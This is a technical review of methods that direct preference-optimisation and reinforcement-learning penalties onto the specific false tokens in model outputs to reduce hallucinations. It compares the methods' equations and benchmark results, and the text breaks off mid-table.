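To find out which tokens receive the reward, the team scored the same chest X-ray reports with three models, trained with DPO, MMedPO and FIRE-MPO. MMedPO weights each pair by clinical importance but still rewards whole responses. A tagging program marked the medical terms in each report. The team then added up the log-ratios of the medical tokens under each model and noted which model gave the highest total. They did the same for the other tokens. For reports with medical errors, they looked for the lowest total instead. They compared models on the same tokens, rather than comparing tokens within one response, because a token's log-ratio also reflects how the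 token changes the expected reward from the rest of the text.

| Share of reports on which the model won | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports, medical tokens | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct reports, other tokens | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Incorrect reports, medical tokens | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Incorrect reports, other tokens | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

With three models, each would win 33.3% of the time by chance. FIRE-MPO won far more often than that on medical tokens and slightly less often on the rest, so it did not just drift further than the others on all tokens. The 59.0% figure is the share of comparisons won, not a share of the reward, and the test does not measure the size of each win. The test also omits RRPO and Mask-DPO, the methods most similar to FIRE-MPO.

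DPO's 14.0% may also bear on the claim of gradient concentration. In the benchmark results below, DPO's scores on medical questions are identical to those of a separate run on edited model answers, so the DPO model probably trained on near-identical pairs too. If the reward test used the same model, such pairs alone were much less effective at directing the reward to medical terms than a loss that excludes everything else.

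### Keeping the rest of the text in place

A loss that covers only a few words asks nothing of the others. All words share the model's parameters, though, so an update that makes "left lung" more likely than "right lung" also shifts predictions elsewhere. Sarkar and Etemad feared that a model would exploit this by giving short, incomplete answers that contain the right phrases. Their remedy is an anchor, the drift penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over the next token:

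$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and otherwise it depends on their order. Forward KL puts the reference model first and reverse KL puts the trained model first. Suppose a report begins "The lungs are", and training changes the next word in one of two ways:

| | Reference model | Drops a good option | Adds a strange one |
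|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| "normal" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| "absent" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Forward KL mainly penalises the model for losing wording that the reference model would use. It also penalises adding words that are unlikely under the reference model, but reverse KL penalises this more than twice as heavily here. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two directions in the same way and found reverse KL better for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Forward KL pushes each logit by the reference model's probability minus the current one. This push is zero at the start and grows as the model drifts from the reference, so it limits changes to the surrounding text without opposing the first corrections.

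Sarkar and Etemad trained LongVU, a seven-billion-parameter video model, and found that the anchor produced a larger average gain across four benchmarks than the narrow reward did. One of the benchmarks, VideoHallucer, tests for hallucinations.

| Training | Average gain | VideoHallucer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.2 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 40.9 |
| RRPO without KL | 0.6 | 39.1 |
| RRPO without span rewards | 1.7 | 43.0 |
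| RRPO | 2.5 | 44.0 |

Span rewards did not reduce hallucinations without the anchor, but added 0.8 points on average with it. However, an anchor alone is not always as effective. TDPO, which adds a token-level KL term to DPO, scored 71.0% in Gu and colleagues' tests, compared with 68.4% for DPO and 77.5% for Mask-DPO.

The benchmark results for FIRE-MPO include a more extreme case. The averages below cover two sets of medical questions and a set of X-ray reports. The X-ray reports are scored with GREEN, a measure of medical correctness.

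| | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B: average | HuatuoGPT: reports | Qwen3-VL-4B: average | Qwen3-VL: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 72.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 71.7 | 62.7 | 71.1 |
| Mask-DPO | 61.5 | 58.4 | 66.1 | 75.1 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 80.7 | 67.4 | 76.2 |

FIRE-MPO has the best average on both models. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues removed its KL terms on HuatuoGPT, the report score fell from 80.70 to 58.42, well below the untrained model's score. They conclude that fine-grained rewards are unusable without the KL terms.

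The results for Qwen3-VL contradict this as a general rule. Mask-DPO, which has no KL term, improved the reports by three points and beat RRPO, which does have a KL term. The model did not collapse in Mask-DPO's original experiments on Llama either. One mathematics score fell by five points, but a science score rose by five and three other scores changed by less than three points.

The collapse also doesn't look like the shortcut that Sarkar and Etemad feared, in which the model writes short, incomplete reports. That would mainly lower recall, the share of true findings that a report mentions. On HuatuoGPT, Mask-DPO lowered recall only from 58.5% to 55.6%, but it lowered precision, the share of reported findings that are correct, from 76.4% to 59.0%.

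On HuatuoGPT, Mask-DPO's scores in the table are identical to those of FIRE-MPO without its KL terms, and RRPO's are identical to those of FIRE-MPO with only forward KL. The Mask-DPO and RRPO rows are therefore probably stripped-down versions of FIRE-MPO trained on its edited pairs. We can use them to compare losses, but we can learn little from them about Mask-DPO's sentence labels or RRPO's original data. The match also makes it unclear whether the runs without KL used the noisy scans, but removing the scans from the otherwise complete FIRE-MPO lowered its average only from 69.7 to 69.3. The effects of the narrow reward and the anchor are harder to separate, because no run combined whole-response DPO with the KL terms.

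The presence of the anchor seems to matter much more than its direction. The report score was 78.8 with forward KL alone, 81.0 with reverse KL alone and 80.7 with both. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues attribute the whole 22-point drop to the removal of forward KL, but this cannot be right, because the score was 81.0 with reverse KL alone. Using both directions raised the three-part average by 0.7 over the better single direction, but the paper does not report variation between runs.

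It is also unclear which tokens FIRE-MPO anchors. The formula sums the KL terms over all tokens, but the published code keeps only those at the differing phrases. If the experiments used that code, FIRE-MPO avoided the collapse without directly anchoring the surrounding text, so unconstrained words would not fully explain the collapse.

An anchor also limits correct changes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when training rewards correct answers, a KL penalty on all of the model's output keeps the optimal accuracy below 100%. By its formula, a model that starts with 50% correct answers would stop at about 95% with a forward KL weight of 0.1, and at 99.5% with a weight of 0.01. Preference optimisation differs from that setting but involves the same trade-off.

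### Can labels for whole responses do as well?

Labelling sentences or phrases takes effort, and Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, do without it. Their method, F-DPO, needs one label per response: $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a falsehood. It starts from general preference data, in which judges sometimes favour a confident falsehood. A fluent answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital may beat a plain "Canberra". When the chosen response is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin $m$ from the lead whenever only the rejected response is false:

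$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - m\,(h_l - h_w)]\big)$$

The margin keeps training focused on pairs with a factual difference. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on a pair whose log-ratios differ by 30 is 5% of its maximum. With the recommended margin of 100, the weight is still 99.9%, and it falls to half only when the difference reaches 100. F-DPO therefore changes how much a pair counts, but it still applies the same weight to every token in a response, whether or not that token contributes to the error.

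Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. The table gives the share of answers with hallucinations for four of them.

| | Untrained | DPO | DPO with swaps | Margin without swaps | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

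F-DPO beat DPO on all seven models and beat the untrained version on all but Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. The margin usually helped more than the swaps. One reason may be that, without swaps, a margin of 100 works in reverse on a wrongly ordered pair. The pair then starts with a large lead and gets almost no weight, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The gains were smaller or absent on some other tests. On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, rates were already low and changed little. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

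F-DPO's fall from 42.4% to 8.4% doesn't show that it works better than Mask-DPO, because the two are measured differently. Mask-DPO's score is the share of sentences that are true, whereas F-DPO's rate is the share of whole answers that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10, so an answer with one wrong date may well pass. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, although its scores correlated well with human ones (0.8) on a sample.

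The baselines differ even more. Gu and colleagues compared Mask-DPO with DPO on pairs already ranked by factuality, so their ablation measures the effect of finer labels. Chaduvula and colleagues compared F-DPO with DPO on general preferences, so their ablation measures the effect of using factuality labels at all. They did not test any method that labels parts of a response.

F-DPO's data may also localise the errors to some extent. GPT-4o-mini labelled the existing responses, and a language model then rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. If a rewrite keeps most of the original wording and is paired with the original as the rejected response, the pair resembles a minimal-edit pair. F-DPO's results therefore show that response-level labels can reduce serious errors substantially, but not that finer labels are unnecessary. Testing whether finer labels are necessary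 would require training the same model on the same factuality-ranked pairs, with and without the mask and with and without the margin, and counting the errors with a judge that was not involved in the labelling.

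## Can the decisive tokens be found without factual labels?

Labelling false sentences or phrases requires checking them against known facts. Several methods avoid this by looking for the decisive tokens in the model's own probabilities, gradients or attention. On chat, mathematics and code, training with the resulting token weights often outperforms plain DPO. But none of these papers measures how often the weights pick out false statements, and there are reasons to expect that they would miss many of them.

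### The reward that DPO gives each token

The most obvious signal is DPO's implicit reward, because it is already a sum over tokens. Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the decision is the next token $y_t$. Let $r$ be the reward for a single token, and let $V(s)$ be the best total reward, net of the penalty for drift, that a model can expect from state $s$ onwards. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, let $\rho^*_t$ be the log-ratio of the token $y_t$, its log-probability under $\pi^*$ minus that under the reference model. Then

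$$\beta\,\rho^*_t = \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + r(s_t, y_t)$$

The log-ratio therefore mixes the reward for the token itself with the change in what the model can expect afterwards.

Preference labels alone cannot determine which token should lose reward for an error. Suppose an answer loses one point for giving the pressure limit as 75.0 MPa instead of 70.0. One reward function deducts the point at the digit 5, and another deducts it at the next token. Every possible response gets the same total under both, so both predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model. In general, we can add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the end of a response. These additions, called potential-based shaping, sum to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so infinitely many token-level rewards fit the same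 preferences equally well.

The optimal model's log-ratios are the same for all of these reward functions. They penalise each token by how much it lowers the expected outcome, which is a sensible convention. But a true word can lower the expected outcome by leading into a mistake, and a false word may have no effect if the mistake was already certain. A model in training is also not optimal, so its log-ratios are noisy. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that earlier work on token-level reward models found that the implicit reward can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks.

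### Credit from log-ratios

Zhao and colleagues suspect that this noise is mostly a problem early in training. Se-DPO therefore recalculates each token's credit $c_t$ at every step and uses it as a weight in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^{w}\,\hat r_t^{w} - \sum_t c_t^{l}\,\hat r_t^{l}\Big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the token's implicit reward. The credits are derived by treating $\hat r_t$ as a true token reward plus noise. The weights that minimise noise for a fixed total signal are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Neither quantity is observable, so the size of $\hat r_t$ is used in place of the size of the true reward, and the reference model's entropy in place of the variance. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

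A small network with 16 hidden units turns these two numbers into a credit, and a final step scales the credits so that they average 1 within each response. For the first 4% of training, all credits are 1 because the log-ratios are still close to zero. In one run, the method increased training time by about 7%.

In a separate run that tracked the credits, the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top 20% at the end. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20% on average, so the early ranking predicts the final one poorly. For the raw size of the log-ratios, Zhao and colleagues report an overlap of 56%. The 33.6% overlap shows that credit changes during training, but not that it moves towards the tokens that matter.

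The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on about 60,000 pairs of its own answers that a reward model had ranked. "Frozen credit" means the credits stay fixed after the warm-up.

| | DPO | Frozen credit | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's AlpacaEval answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, but it still led by nine points after correcting for length. The drop on MT-Bench is a more serious concern. When a different reward model ranked the pairs, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, role play, science and humanities, but only 3.9 on mathematics and 4.5 on reasoning.

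The frozen baseline is weak because it fixes the credits just after the warm-up, when the log-ratios are least informative. TGDPO, which takes its token rewards from a separately trained model, is a better comparison. It scored 42.5% on AlpacaEval and 40.5% on Arena-Hard. On a smaller Llama model, it scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.2% for Se-DPO.

Dividing by entropy may give too little credit to the tokens where the model is unsure of a fact. If the reference model gives three candidate digits probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. If it predicts a unit of measurement with a probability of 0.98 and there is one alternative, the entropy is 0.10. At equal log-ratios, dividing by entropy would give the unit about nine times as much credit as the digit. The network need not follow this ratio exactly, and Zhao and colleagues found that entropy was less informative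 about noise where log-ratios were large. They did not test how the network treats names, dates or figures.

Log-ratios also miss errors that were already in the reference model. If the reference model gave a wrong date a probability of 0.9 and training has not changed that, the log-ratio is zero. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) has the same limitation because it adds a penalty for tokens in the rejected response whose log-ratios are unusually high. Ji and Wan show one example where the highest scores fall on a hallucinated phrase, but do not count how often this happens.

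### Credit from gradients

GAW-PO uses gradients to work out what a penalty on a token would do to the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues change only the rejected side of the DPO loss, where they multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight $w_t$. For each rejected token they take the gradient of its log-probability, $g_t$, and compare it with two directions. One is the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, $g_{\text{pair}}$, and the other is the average of such gradients over the whole data set, $g_{\text{global}}$:

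$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\text{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high score means that making the token less likely would also make the chosen response, or chosen responses in general, less likely. The token then gets a smaller penalty. Here is an invented example with three tokens from a rejected answer:

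| Token | Score against own pair | Score against average | $s_t$ | Divided by largest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "MPa" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| comma | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| wrong digit "5" | −3 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

In DPO all three tokens have a weight of 1, so the wrong digit gets a third of the total. Here it gets 45%.

GAW-PO can shift only a little of the downward push onto the wrong tokens, because its scaled score lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73. In the biography with 2 wrong tokens out of 200, the most favourable weights possible would raise the wrong year's share of the downward coefficients from 1% to 2.7%. The other 97.3% would still fall on correct tokens, which a mask would exclude.

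This weighting also stops the shared words before the edit from cancelling in minimal-edit pairs. They have a weight of 1 in the chosen response and at most 0.73 in the rejected one, so training raises their probability. That should counteract likelihood displacement, but part of the update then goes to words that are the same in both responses.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on general preference pairs and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks over three runs. GAW-PO scored 41.99 and DPO scored 41.02. The largest gains were 4.4 points on a set of reasoning tasks and 3.4 on a coding test. However, GAW-PO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and DPO's was 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at large values of β.

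The scores of DPO and GAW-PO diverged when β was small. DPO did best at around β = 0.02 and had lost almost all of its performance by β = 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002, above DPO's best score. But much of this stability comes from penalising rejected tokens less overall, rather than from choosing which ones to penalise. A control that gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average, scored 45.73, and random weights scored 44.46. Choosing the tokens therefore added about two points over equal weights, and more than half of that came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO led by 13 points.

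TI-DPO, which Ning Yang and colleagues published in 2026, also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. A large gradient means the output depends strongly on the token, whether the token is right or wrong. The method then mixes this measure with a bell-shaped weighting by position, which is unrelated to factual accuracy. In Dutulescu and colleagues' tests, TI-DPO averaged 40.91, slightly below DPO, although their version left out one component of the original loss.

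### Contrasting models, attention and frequency

An earlier method, cDPO, compares two models. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on its correct solutions to mathematics problems and another on its incorrect ones. With their settings, the score of a token in an incorrect solution is

$$s_t \propto \frac{P_{+}(y_t)^2}{P_{-}(y_t)}$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are its probabilities under the two models. Each rejected token gets the weight $1 - s_t$, so a token that the second model favours and the first does not gets nearly the full penalty. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K was 77.2% with cDPO, 70.5% with DPO and 75.4% with DPO plus a likelihood term for the chosen response. On the harder MATH500, the figures were 33.4%, 29.4% and 32.3%. The method needs to know which final answers are correct, but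 not where the solutions go wrong.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to judge which of two responses is better, and weights each response token by the attention the model pays to it when giving its verdict. The model judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce bias. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO, but DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 54.0% to 52.1%.

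The tokens with the highest average weights include "True", "False", "Yes" and "No", but this may be because the answers containing them are short. The weights add up to 1 within each response, so any token in a very short answer gets a large share, and words such as "True" and "Neutral" often make up most of an answer. The judging prompt is also about general quality. Even a prompt about accuracy would help only if the model could detect the error. Huang and colleagues leave knowledge questions to future work.

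The simplest proposal uses only word counts. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops roughly the 50 most frequent token types, mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", from the loss. In one chat data set, 69 types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mask raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 50.4% with plain DPO to 53.1%, while masking the same number of types at random gave 50.2%. The result is sensitive to the cut-off. Masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO.

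A mask like this could remove the tokens that carry a fact. In an appendix, Saini and colleagues' list of frequent types for the Qwen2.5 tokeniser includes the digits 0 to 5. With that mask, a pair that differs only in 70.0 and 75.0 MPa would lose both differing digits, and the direct training signal would come only from unmasked words after the number, such as "MPa". The same would happen with 1911 and 1921. A shorter list in the main text contains no digits, so it is unclear whether the trained models used a mask that included digits.

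### Importance is not falsity

A preference can depend on tone, length or format, and a method that finds the tokens behind it will then pick out tokens that affect those qualities. Even when the preference depends only on correctness, the decisive token is often not itself an error. Lin and colleagues tested this on 200 incorrect solutions by sampling 64 continuations from each token. They called a token critical if it was the first from which no continuation reached the right answer and if continuations from later tokens rarely reached it either. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and making the model use a different word there, such as "paid", often led to the right answer.

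People also marked the actual error in each solution. The critical token differed from the marked error in 65% of GSM8K solutions and 87% of MATH solutions. In GSM8K, it came before the error about as often as after it. The mismatch was less common for calculation errors, at 57% in GSM8K, and may be less common still for a wrong date or name that nothing later depends on. But the result shows that a signal can be useful for reaching the right answer without reliably identifying which words are false.

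No paper on these methods reports a factuality score such as FActScore. The closest measurements are Dutulescu and colleagues' results on GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests that require both knowledge and reasoning. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers many school and university subjects.

| Accuracy | Before training | DPO | TI-DPO | GAW-PO | GAW-PO, β = 0.002 | Equal weights, β = 0.002 |
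|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.5% | 33.3% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| MMLU | 66.8% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% |

At the standard β of 0.1, GAW-PO scored one point higher than DPO on MMLU but 3.5 points lower on GPQA, where it fell below the untrained model. At the low β, selecting tokens added two points on MMLU and made no clear difference on GPQA. Neither benchmark measures how often a model makes false statements in its own writing.

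Dutulescu and colleagues also show the weights for one answer with factual errors, which describes osmium tetroxide and aluminium oxide as "strongly basic". Osmium tetroxide is acidic, and aluminium oxide reacts with both acids and bases. The word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. This is the desired pattern, but GAW-PO compares tokens with the chosen response rather than with the truth. If the chosen response contained the same mistake, the mistake would probably get a low weight. If the chosen response did not mention the compound, a false statement about it might get much the same weight as a true one.

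Ranking pairs by factuality would remove part of this problem, because the preference would depend on facts. Minimal-edit pairs would allow a direct test, since the position of every error is known. A team could calculate each method's weights on held-out pairs and count how many of the altered tokens in the rejected responses receive weights in the top 20%. Random weights would catch about a fifth of them, and a method that could replace factual labels should catch nearly all.

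## How does reinforcement learning assign blame to individual wrong tokens?

Developers usually finalise preference pairs before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a checker scores them, so training penalises errors that the model currently makes. The most common algorithm, GRPO, still gives each answer a single score. FSPO, RLFH and BALTO replace that score with separate credit for sentences, statements or tokens.

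### One score for every token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and computes a reward $r_i$ for each one. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much training can gain from changing a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates.

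Suppose two of the eight answers contain no errors and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in the two error-free answers gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. If one of those six has 300 tokens and eight are wrong, the other 292 get the same penalty. If all eight answers contain an error, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

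As in DPO, some of the misplaced penalties cancel when a true statement also appears in a clean answer. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether the remaining penalties do harm. They made one GRPO update on a single maths problem at a time and measured how the likelihood of the correct solutions changed. On some problems this likelihood barely rose or fell, and it usually rose much more without the penalties. The incorrect solutions to these problems were often nearly correct, like a summary with one wrong figure. But training without penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%, so penalties are useful overall.

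The harm was larger in image descriptions. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions out of 100, combining accuracy with coverage of the objects in the image. The untrained model scored 64.2. Offline DPO raised this to 70.0, but GRPO lowered it to 51.4. Their method, SCAPO, which rewards each clause separately for the objects it names, reached 78.7. Both GRPO and SCAPO used the same object labels, but SCAPO also drops GRPO's comparison of each description with the others in its group, so finer credit may not explain the whole gap.

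Finding the wrong tokens does not help much if the whole answer then gets a single score. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to mark unsupported spans, then converts the marked share of the text into one negative reward for the whole answer. Varying the size of the penalty by token is not enough either. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies GRPO's advantage by a different positive weight for each token, so true tokens in a low-scoring answer are still penalised.

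### FSPO: changing the sign for a sentence

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) designed FSPO for models that reason at length before answering. Such models often learn from rewards for the final answer alone, which ignore false statements in the reasoning. In Li and Ng's tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

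In FSPO, a verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with the supplied evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, and FSPO then reverses the sign wherever it disagrees with the verifier:

| Sentence | Response with advantage +0.8 | Response with advantage −0.8 |
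|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Contradicted | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Neither | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The size of the advantage still depends on the whole response. A false sentence gets a heavy penalty in an unusually good response and almost none in an average one. If all the responses in a group score the same, a false sentence gets no penalty. The true words in a penalised sentence are penalised too.

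Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 maths problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, although ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of this. Their learning curves are better evidence that the sign changes help, because FSPO kept scoring higher on HaluEval than GRPO with the same factuality reward but no sign changes. However, HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise the correct answer rather than write one.

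### RLFH: a reward at the end of each statement

RLFH, an earlier method, assigns rewards to statements instead of sentences. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, use the model being trained as its own judge. The model splits its answer into atomic statements, checks each against retrieved Wikipedia passages and rates its informativeness from 1 to 5. Each statement's truthfulness reward goes to its last token. For Qwen2.5-7B and a statement rated 4 for informativeness, the reward is +0.45 if the statement is correct, −1.0 if the judge cannot verify it and −1.7 if it is wrong.

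These values determine how cautious the model should become. If we ignore unverifiable statements, this reward alone makes a statement worth including only when it is at least 79% likely to be correct. But each sentence also earns an informativeness reward, which is +0.83 for a sentence with one statement rated 4, whether or not that statement is true. This lowers the threshold to 40%. With the values chosen for Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is 57%.

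The reward is attached to one token, but the update also affects earlier tokens. RLFH uses PPO, in which a second network predicts the reward still to come. Ignoring those predictions and assuming no further discounting, RLFH's settings pass 60% of a reward to the token ten places earlier and 8% to the token fifty places earlier. If the second network learns to predict a lower reward as soon as a wrong year appears, more of the blame falls on the year; otherwise, some of it falls on the correct words before the year.

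Wen and colleagues also compared rewards for units of different sizes. The table gives the average FActScore on three sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | Reward per response | Per sentence | Per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

Rewarding smaller units produced better scores on both models. However, the score excludes unanswered questions, and Qwen answered 65% of the biography prompts when rewarded per response but only 59% when rewarded per statement.

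### BALTO: a penalty for the smallest wrong span

BALTO narrows the penalty to the wrong words within a statement. Li and colleagues designed it for faithfulness errors, so every question comes with source documents. A separate language model, the labeller, extracts the checkable claims from each answer, compares them with the documents and returns the smallest wrong part of each false claim. If an answer reports that revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024 and only the figure is wrong, the labeller returns "11.4%". A program finds this text in the answer and maps it to tokens. If the labeller cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.

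Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens in the answer and $N^+$ the number of tokens in true claims. The advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{token in a true claim} \\ 0 & \text{any other token} \end{cases}$$

The last group includes connecting words and the words in a false claim that are not themselves wrong. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 true ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each true token gets +0.05, so the penalties and rewards both total 3. If each true token got a fixed +1, rewards would total 60 against penalties of 3, and training would mostly reinforce the existing answer and encourage padding with safe facts.

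These advantages do not depend on the other answers in the group, so the model can learn even when all eight contain errors. An answer without errors produces no update, again to avoid rewarding padding. The objective also divides each answer's terms by its combined number of wrong and true tokens, which is 63 here. If the answer had the same 3 wrong tokens but 600 true ones, each wrong token would get about a tenth of the current penalty.

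The positive weights apply to true tokens elsewhere in the answer, not to the correct replacement for the wrong one, so the balance only loosely fits Li and colleagues' description of moving probability from unsupported content to supported content. In the earlier example, the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1. If it writes the wrong digit, the penalty raises the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so most of the upward push goes to the right digit. If the right digit had a probability of 0.1 and the other tokens 0.6, most of the push would go to other wrong tokens. A minimal-edit pair, by contrast, specifies the right digit.

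This may matter less for faithfulness errors, where the model can copy the right figure from the document, than for errors in recalled knowledge. The model can also learn from an answer that contains the right figure, but BALTO reinforces that figure only if the answer has an error elsewhere.

### How far the variance theorem reaches

Because training uses a random sample of answers, the gradient is noisy. Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's gradient has a lower variance than GRPO's under certain conditions. They treat each gradient as a weighted sum of token gradients that all have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. In BALTO, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $2N^-$, so the variance is at most $4(N^-)^2\sigma^2$, however the token gradients are correlated. GRPO gives all $T$ tokens the weight $A$, and $A^2$ averages 1. If the token gradients are not negatively correlated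 on average, its variance is at least $T\sigma^2$. BALTO's variance is therefore lower whenever

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T$$

In the pilot study, 2.77% of tokens were wrong. If every answer had the same share of wrong tokens, the condition would hold only for answers shorter than $1/(4 \times 0.0277^2)$, or about 326 tokens. A 600-token answer would have 16.6 wrong tokens, making the left-hand side 1,105. In practice, the number of wrong tokens varies between answers, and squaring gives extra weight to answers with many errors. If the standard deviation of this number equalled its mean, the limit would fall to 163 tokens.

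The theorem also leaves out clipping and division by length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. GRPO divides by the full length of an answer, while BALTO divides by only the number of tokens labelled wrong or true. If the labelled tokens make up half of the answer, the limit falls from 326 tokens to 81.

BALTO can fail the condition and still be less noisy than GRPO, because the condition allows for the worst possible correlations between token gradients. If the gradients were independent, the answer with 3 wrong and 60 true tokens would have a variance of $3.15\sigma^2$ under BALTO and, on average, at least $63\sigma^2$ under GRPO.

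Lower variance is not an advantage in itself, however, because dividing all of BALTO's weights by ten would cut the variance by a factor of 100 without making the signal any clearer. The same objection applies to the measured gradient norms, which averaged 0.020 for BALTO and 0.145 to 0.214 for GRPO. BALTO's faithfulness also rose in fewer training steps than GRPO's or FSPO's on all three data sets, which is more persuasive evidence.

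A second theorem shows that GRPO's penalty for an error grows without limit as errors become rare. In a group of eight answers, though, the largest penalty is −2.65, which occurs when one answer is bad and the other seven are good.

### Coarser and noisier labels

Li and colleagues tested variants of BALTO with Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. Their combined score is the share of answers without errors multiplied by the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answers.

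| Variant | Answers without errors | Answers with enough claims | Combined score |
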